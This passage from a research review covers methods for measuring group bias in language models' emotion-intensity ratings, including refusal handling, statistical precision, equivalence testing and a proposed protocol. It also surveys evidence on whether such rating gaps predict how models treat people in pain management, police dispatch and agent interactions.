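| 50, 60, 70, 80 | First event | 5 | 0 | 6.7 |
| 50, 60, 70, 80 | Third and fourth events | 5 | 15 | 0 |

In the first case, the model rates the groups alike, but dropping only the refused rating removes B's most intense event and creates a gap of 6.7 points. In the second, the same method hides a real gap because the missing event is B's mildest. Dropping the event for both groups means they are always compared on the same events, so it can't create a gap when the model rates each event the same for both. It can still hide one, as in the third case, where the model rates B lower only on the events it refuses.

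Dropping a refused event for every group also discards more data as the number of identities grows. If a model refuses 1% of prompts at random, about 70% of events remain across the 36 pairs of religion labels in Hou and colleagues' design, but fewer than 1% remain across the 484 pairs of nationality labels. Real refusals cluster on the same events, so the loss would be smaller. A compromise is to drop an event only from comparisons that include a refused rating. Each comparison then stays matched, although the set of events may differ slightly between comparisons.

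Researchers can also calculate how much the missing ratings could change the gap. If the model refused 2% of the ratings for one group, that group's mean would be 2 points higher with the blanks filled with 100 than with 0. A gap of 10 points would remain in either case, while a gap of 1 point might not. With Kimi's rate of 6.6%, the range would be 6.6 points. Weeber and colleagues excluded invalid replies, but these were only 0.98% of the total, so the possible effect was small on average.

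The refusal rate for each group is also a result. A model that rates a Christian's grief but declines to rate a Jew's treats the two groups differently, even if the ratings it does give are equal.

### Events, labels and wordings as samples

When the same events appear with both labels, it is natural to analyze the difference between each event's two ratings. If ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points across events and the two ratings of the same event have a correlation of 0.875, the differences have a standard deviation of √(2 × 20² × 0.125) = 10 points. A comparison that ignored the pairing would need eight times as many events for the same precision.

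With 6,050 events, the standard error of the mean difference is 10/√6,050, or about 0.13 points, so any gap above a quarter of a point is statistically significant. Significance doesn't show that the gap would persist with other labels or another phrasing of the question, and the same limit applies to the names in the Equity Evaluation Corpus.

Phrasing can substantially change the result. In *Readable, Faithful, Used*, Robbani (2026) compared how Mistral-7B represents groups internally with how those groups differ in opinion surveys. For groups defined by race and religion, the correlation was 0.07 with one phrasing of the identity and 0.27 when the representations were averaged over four phrasings.

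If events, labels and wordings are all samples, the standard error of the gap is roughly

SE = √(s_e²/n_e + s_l²/n_l + s_w²/n_w)

where n_e, n_l and n_w are the numbers of events, pairs of labels and wordings, and each s is the standard deviation of the gap across that source. The table assumes standard deviations of 10 points for events, 1.5 for labels and 1 for wordings (invented figures).

| Events | Label pairs | Wordings | Standard error in points |
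|---|---|---|---|
| 6,050 | 4 | 3 | 0.96 |
| 300 | 4 | 3 | 1.11 |
| 300 | 8 | 3 | 0.97 |

Doubling the number of labels and using only 300 events gives almost the same precision as the full set, with a tenth of the answers. A test with one label per religion can't estimate the variation between labels. If it uses only "a Hindu", extending its result to "someone who practises Hinduism" is an assumption.

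Repeated answers about the same material aren't independent either. In one experiment, Robbani used 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of groups, but calculated significance from the 12 pairs, not the 240 results. AlDahoul and colleagues used the same headlines for all 12 personas and estimated uncertainty by resampling whole headlines.

Comparing many groups also produces apparent gaps by chance. Twenty-one nationalities form 210 pairs, so at the usual 5% level about 10 would appear to differ even if no real differences existed. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests, as Kiritchenko and Mohammad did, limits the chance of even one false alarm but misses many real differences. AlDahoul and colleagues instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction on 368 comparisons, which keeps the expected share of false alarms among the significant results at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction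 suits a broad search for gaps, but a claim about one pair needs the stricter method or a new test.

### Showing that a gap is small

As AlDahoul and colleagues point out, a non-significant gap does not establish parity. Showing parity requires an equivalence test, which checks whether the gap falls within a set margin. That margin is the largest gap that would be too small to matter, and researchers have to set it by judging how people will use the ratings.

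The usual way to show that a gap is within a margin of 2 points of zero on a 100-point scale is to run two one-sided tests, one to show that the gap is above −2 and another to show that it is below +2. At the 5% level, both tests succeed exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −2 and +2.

If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 10 and there is no true gap, the number of events needed for a 90% chance of success is

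n = (10 × (1.645 + 1.645) / 2)² ≈ 271

The first 1.645 comes from the 5% level of each test. The second comes from the 10% chance of failure, split equally between estimates that fall too low and too high. With 271 events the standard error is 0.61 points, so the 90% interval extends 1 point on either side of the estimate. The test therefore succeeds if the estimate falls within 1 point of zero, which happens 90% of the time when the true gap is zero.

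| Change to the example | Events needed |
|---|---|
| None | 271 |
| True gap of 1 point | 857 |
| Standard deviation of 20 | 1,083 |
| Margin of 1 point | 1,083 |
| Different events for each group, with ratings that have a standard deviation of 20 | 2,165 per group |

A small study can't show parity, whatever its result. With 30 events, the confidence interval extends 3 points either side of the estimate, so it can't fit inside a margin of 2 points either side of zero. In a large study, a gap can be statistically significant and still pass the equivalence test. With 6,050 events, an estimated gap of 1 point is clearly above zero and clearly below 2.

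These calculations cover only variation between events. With the invented figures for four label pairs and three wordings, the interval would extend about 1.6 points either side of the estimate even with unlimited events. The estimate would then have to fall within about 0.4 points of zero to pass, so a convincing claim of parity between groups needs more labels and wordings.

A claim that a model treats five religions alike requires all ten pairs to pass an equivalence test. The significance threshold needs no correction for multiple comparisons because a single failure is enough to block the claim, but all ten pairs are less likely to pass than any one pair alone.

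A model can also pass the test by rating nearly every event the same, as GPT-6 Luna did with places. The test is informative only if the model gives clearly different ratings to mild and intense events.

### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following design would take 13,500 ratings per model for five religions, with 300 events, three labels for each religion and three wordings.

1. Before collecting any ratings, decide whose identity will vary (the perceiver's, the experiencer's or the user's), which comparisons matter most and what margin counts as negligible.
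2. Choose events that range from mild to intense, name the emotion in the prompt, and analyse events that concern the groups themselves separately.
3. Use several labels for each group and several wordings of the prompt. Mention no other attributes, and include an unlabelled person as a reference.
4. Ask for one emotion at a time on a scale that starts at 0 for "not at all", and let the model say that it cannot give a rating. Repeat part of the test on a second scale.
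5. Plot the individual ratings to find favoured numbers, ceilings and runs of zeros, and check that intense events score higher than mild ones.
6. Report refusals for each group, drop a refused event from both sides of a comparison, and calculate how far the missing ratings could move the gap.
7. Report each gap in scale points, paired by event, with an interval that allows for variation between events, labels and wordings. Correct for the number of comparisons.
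8. Claim parity only if an equivalence test supports it.
9. Repeat the main comparison with another identity cue, such as names that the model demonstrably associates with the group, and report the two results separately.

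## Whether intensity gaps predict how models treat people

Hou and colleagues warn that people increasingly communicate with the help of language models, so prejudice in a model could affect how people treat one another. This concern depends on two assumptions, either of which could be wrong: that a model shows less empathy for an out-group member when it rates that person's sadness lower, and that a system that shows less empathy will treat the person worse.

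### From intensity to empathy

Rating someone's sadness at 60 instead of 70 is a judgement about how sad that person is and doesn't measure concern for them. For example, a nurse can think a patient is only mildly upset and still be kind.

Hou and colleagues describe predicted intensity as a proxy, "following human studies in psychology", and say they want to find out what prejudice between groups the models have learned. They don't claim that models feel empathy. But a proxy is only useful if it varies with what it stands for, and this is uncertain even in people, since Cikara and colleagues found a clear gap in empathy but not in perceived intensity. In a model without empathy, the rating has to stand for something observable, such as the warmth of a reply or a decision about whether to help. Hou and colleagues did not measure either.

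The effect of an intensity gap also depends on the emotion. A lower rating for sadness might mean less comfort, but a lower rating for anger could help someone, because a person who seems furious may get a warning instead of an apology. Most of the systems Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested predicted more anger for sentences with African American names. This would count as a bias in favour of Black people if higher intensity always meant more empathy, but it more likely reflects a hostile stereotype. Hou and colleagues average over twelve emotions, including anger, joy and boredom, so their overall gap would not show who gets worse treatment even if intensity fully determined treatment.

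### The role-play objection

A model prompted with "You are a Hindu" may be predicting what a Hindu would say. A low rating for a Muslim's sadness would then reflect the bias it predicts in a Hindu rather than its own. If this explains the gaps, stricter instructions to stay in character should widen them. Such instructions widened the gaps in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B but not in Llama-3.1-70B, so this explanation fits some models better than others.

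Even where it fits, the prediction can be wrong. If real Hindus would rate a Muslim's sadness the same as a Hindu's, a predicted gap attributes to Hindus a prejudice they don't have. This stereotypes the perceiver instead of the experiencer, and nobody has collected the human ratings that would reveal it.

Another reply is that deployed systems also have personas. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents as typically built around a stable profile that fixes their identity and role. Someone who gets a cold answer from a companion character is no better off because the model was playing a role. This reply is strongest for companions, game characters and simulated populations. Most commercial profiles probably specify a job, such as tutor or customer service agent, rather than a religion. A result for "You are a Hindu" is weak evidence of how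 an assistant with no assigned identity behaves.

Researchers could separate prediction from bias by asking a model without a persona how strongly a Hindu would say the person felt the emotion, and then how strongly the person actually felt it. A gap that appears only in the first answer would support the role-play explanation.

### Directions for empathy inside the model

Ha and colleagues looked for empathy inside Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They searched the models' activations, the numbers each layer produces as it processes text, for patterns that go with three features of a supportive reply: expressing warmth or concern (emotional reactions), showing an understanding of the person's situation (interpretations), and asking about it (explorations). Automatic classifiers scored each feature from 0 to 2.

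For each feature, they ran 100 replies that had it and 100 that lacked it through the model and recorded the activations at the end of each reply. They averaged the activations for each set and subtracted one average from the other to get a "direction", a list of numbers they could add to the activations while the model was writing. Adding a direction at layer 15 raised the intended score in all three models.

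They then had the models answer 200 posts from people seeking support, under various personas. The table shows how the score for emotional reactions changed compared with the persona "a person".

| Persona | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic person | +0.18 | +0.10 | +0.16 |
| Cynical person | −0.55 | −0.74 | −0.39 |
| White person | −0.04 | −0.11 | −0.13 |
| Black person | −0.11 | −0.10 | −0.13 |

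The Black and White personas scored almost the same in Qwen and Mistral. In Llama, the Black persona expressed slightly less warmth than the White one, but its interpretation score was 0.48 higher than that of "a person". Whether this persona is less empathic therefore depends on which part of empathy is being compared. The prompts did not specify the race of the person seeking support, so the results can't show in-group bias.

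To see whether the personas worked through the three directions, Ha and colleagues measured how far each persona moved the activations from where they were for "a person". They calculated the share of this shift that the directions captured:

share = (length of the part along the directions)² / (length of the whole shift)²

On average, the empathy directions captured between 2.6% and 3.1% of the squared length of the shift a persona causes, depending on the model. Because this is a share of squared length, a shift of length 10 would have a component of about 1.7 along these directions. Three random directions would be expected to capture less than 0.1%, so the empathy directions capture some of what a persona changes, but most of the change lies outside them.

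The directions could account for more than 3% of the change in empathy scores. A persona also changes vocabulary and style, which add to the total shift, and a small part of the shift could have a large effect on the score. In a second test, which is more informative about correcting a gap, Ha and colleagues added the direction for emotional reactions to Llama under three personas.

| Persona | Score before | Score after |
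|---|---|---|
| A person | 1.14 | 1.26 |
| White person | 1.11 | 1.28 |
| Black person | 1.03 | 1.08 |

All three scores rose, but the Black persona's rose least, so its gap with "a person" grew from 0.11 to 0.18. Applying the same adjustment to every persona therefore didn't remove the gap, at least in this single run of one model. A stronger adjustment for some personas might remove it, but could have side effects. For instance, adding the direction for explorations lowered the other two scores in all three models.

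Ha and colleagues did not ask for intensity ratings, but their method could test the first step of the chain. Researchers could find a direction that raises predicted sadness and check whether adding it also makes replies warmer.

### From ratings to treatment

If treatment depends on predicted intensity, the difference in treatment between two groups is roughly

ΔT = b × ΔI + c

where ΔI is the intensity gap, b is how much the treatment changes for each point of intensity, and c is any effect of identity that bypasses the rating. Suppose a model decides how many counselling sessions to offer, and each point of predicted sadness adds 0.05 sessions (an invented figure). If c is zero, Llama-3.1-8B's nationality gap of 29 points would cost an out-group member about one and a half sessions, while Mistral-7B's half-point gap would make no practical difference. An intensity test measures only ΔI.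 It can't rule out that b is zero, or that c is larger and points the other way.

Research on pain offers the closest evidence on the other two terms, although pain is not a named emotion. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) summarises an experiment by Hoffman and colleagues that gives the chain some support in people. Half of a sample of White medical trainees endorsed false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people, and these beliefs predicted both lower pain ratings and less accurate treatment recommendations for Black patients. The beliefs could have affected ratings and recommendations separately, so the result doesn't show that the lower ratings caused the less accurate recommendations.

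Deb and Rodman (2024), in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race*, repeated the pain-rating part of an earlier study with GPT-4 and Gemini Pro, giving the models the age, sex and training year of each of 222 trainees. Overall, ratings did not differ significantly by the patient's race. In a combined analysis of trainees and models, raters with more false beliefs about race were less likely to give Black patients a high rating. The odds ratio was 0.09 (interval 0.01 to 0.64), so the size of this effect is very uncertain. Because the estimate combines trainees and models, it is also weak evidence about the models alone.

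Young and Matthews tested newer models and collected ratings and treatment decisions together. Their main test used 50 cases written by a clinician, with the patient's race and sex either stated or suggested by a first name. Fourteen models, some in more than one configuration, rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to offer an opioid and at what dose. No other group's average pain rating differed from that of White men by more than 0.17 points, and equivalence tests showed that every difference was within about a quarter of a point.

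The results for decisions were less conclusive. For a few comparisons, the study could not rule out differences of more than 10 percentage points, and up to about 16, in how often a model offered an opioid. More than half of the configurations also offered an opioid to at least 95% of White men, which left little room for a higher rate among other patients. The few differences that remained significant after correction within a configuration favoured Black patients.

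The study found almost no gap in the ratings, so it can't show whether a gap would carry over into treatment. It does show that ratings and treatment can move in opposite directions within one model. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned before answering, it rated pain almost 0.4 points higher but offered an opioid 9 to 13 percentage points less often. The open model gpt-oss 120B changed in the same way when set to reason for longer. Reasoning may have led the models to give more weight to both the patient's suffering and the drug's risks.

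In an earlier version of the test, when the case included the patient's own pain rating, two of four small models repeated that number every time, and the other two did so in 83% and 61% of their answers. The gaps between patients almost disappeared. If models treat statements about emotions similarly, an intensity gap in everyday use would matter mainly for people who describe what happened without saying how strongly they felt.

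### Medical advice and supportive replies

Other medical studies have found mixed results on race. The review *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* describes one study in which GPT-4 recommended advanced imaging less often for underrepresented racial groups, and another that found no racial difference in its diagnostic accuracy. In *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, three Chinese models assessed patients' needs differently depending on characteristics such as ethnicity and income.

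It's also unclear which differences count as worse treatment. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a study by Omar and colleagues of nine models and 1,000 emergency cases. With the clinical details unchanged, the models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures and mental health assessments more often for patients labelled as Black than for the reference group. Urgent care could reflect greater concern, but an unnecessary procedure harms the patient, and a needless mental health assessment may mean that the model gave less weight to a physical complaint.

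Among studies of supportive replies, Malik and colleagues come closest to measuring both the emotions models attribute to users and how the same models respond to them. All four models attributed more sadness to "Confucian" users but explored these users' feelings less in their replies. This is the opposite of what one would expect if more predicted sadness led to more attention, though it is only one group and the sadness scores came from a word list instead of ratings.

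A lower score for a reply matters most if the recipient notices the difference. *The Pursuit of Empathy* (2025) had people rate models' replies for empathy. Non-White participants gave slightly higher ratings than White participants (3.81 versus 3.53 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), but the differences were not significant. Because the study compared how different readers rated replies, it doesn't show whether a model writes worse replies for some of them.

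### Police dispatch

The clearest evidence on religion comes from decisions that involve no emotion rating. In *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch*, Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models transcripts of emergency calls in English and Mandarin. The models assigned each call a priority level from 1 (no police response) to 5 (an immediate specialised response). Each call had two versions, one with a cue to religion or race and one without it. The religious cue was Islamic dress or a Muslim name for the person described, and the racial cue was a description of the suspect as a Black man.

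The religious cues changed the priority by an average of 0.193 levels in absolute value, and the racial cue by 0.082. Whether a cue raised or lowered the priority depended on the situation, as these averages over the eleven models show.

| Call | Added cue | Change in English | Change in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man leaves a backpack at a subway station | Muslim appearance or name | +0.39 | +0.23 |
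| Man with a backpack stands near a monument | Muslim appearance or name | −0.23 | −0.26 |
| Drunk man harasses people outside a bar | Black man | +0.12 | +0.06* |
| Man follows the caller home at night | Black man | −0.22 | −0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant.

A few models produced most of the reduction for the monument. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lowered the priority by 1.7 levels in English and 2.0 in Mandarin. This may be an overcorrection to avoid suggesting that a Muslim is suspicious.

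These results are hard to explain as an effect of empathy on treatment, because the racial label describes the suspect. When a caller says that a Black man is following them, a lower priority means less help for the caller, whose race the transcript doesn't mention. The comparison version gives no race, so the experiment also can't separate the effect of "Black" from the effect of mentioning any race.

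Cues of race, religion or gender changed the priority by an average of 0.207 levels in the nine more ambiguous scenarios, but by only 0.015 in the six with violence in progress. Similarly, names had little influence on Phi-3.5's anger ratings when the sentence already contained "furious" or "annoyed". An intensity test made up of clear-cut events could therefore miss a bias that affects decisions in unclear cases.

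### In-group favouritism in agents

Agents given personas can also treat each other differently depending on how similar their personas are. In *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent with a persona answered a multiple-choice question and then saw two wrong answers, one from an agent with a similar persona and one from an agent with a different persona. With GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B, agents that had first answered correctly were more likely to switch to the similar agent's answer than to the other's.

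Hiding the personas brought the difference close to zero. Instructing GPT-4o to judge the arguments only on their merits also reduced the difference, and worked better than two more elaborate remedies. If telling a model to ignore identity had a similar effect on emotion ratings, developers would have a simple way to reduce intensity gaps. That result would not settle the role-play objection, because the instruction might remove a learned bias or simply get the model to stop role-playing.

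Lei and colleagues also found more favouritism in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate (a correlation of −0.70 between accuracy and favouritism across 57 subjects). They conclude that agents rely more on identity when a question is hard, which would match the dispatch results. But if an agent rarely changes its answer on easy questions, both switching rates are close to zero and can't differ much, which may be a simpler explanation for part of the correlation.

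Accepting someone's answer shows trust rather than care, and these groups differ in general similarity rather than in race or religion. Favouritism between agents may also not extend to people. When Wang and colleagues had agents divide points between two arbitrary groups, the agents favoured their own group, but the effect disappeared when the agents were told that the other group was human.

### A study that would test the whole chain

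No study seems to have tested whether a model's intensity gaps for named emotions predict how that model treats people. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) offers a precedent for the design. It gave models both an association test and a decision task, and found that larger models in the same family showed stronger bias on both.

For emotion intensity, a model could read accounts in which people of different religions describe distressing events. It would rate each person's sadness in one conversation and decide how many counselling sessions to offer them, up to ten, in another. Separate conversations matter because a model that has just given a low rating may choose a decision that matches it. Young and Matthews asked for the rating and the decision in the same answer, so any link between them in that study could partly come from asking for both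 together.

Comparing models would show whether those with larger intensity gaps also have larger treatment gaps. The comparison needs many models because with four, as in Hou and colleagues' experiment, a correlation would have to reach 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level, while with twenty, 0.44 would be enough.

A correlation still wouldn't show that the ratings cause the treatment. To test that, half of the accounts could state the intensity, for example that the person rated their sadness 80 out of 100. Suppose that a model offers Muslims 0.6 fewer sessions than Christians without stated ratings, and 0.2 fewer with them (invented figures). The model's own estimates of sadness would then account for about 0.4 of the 0.6-session gap, provided it gives the same weight to a Muslim's stated rating as to a Christian's. Giving less weight to Muslims' ratings would be another bias, which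 the study could detect by varying the stated number and comparing how much the offers change for each group.

This design needs 7,200 answers per model to cover 300 events, six descriptions of the person (five religions and no label) and two tasks, each with and without a stated intensity of 80. Adding five religious personas would raise the total to 43,200 and test whether any link between ratings and treatment also holds when the model plays a role.
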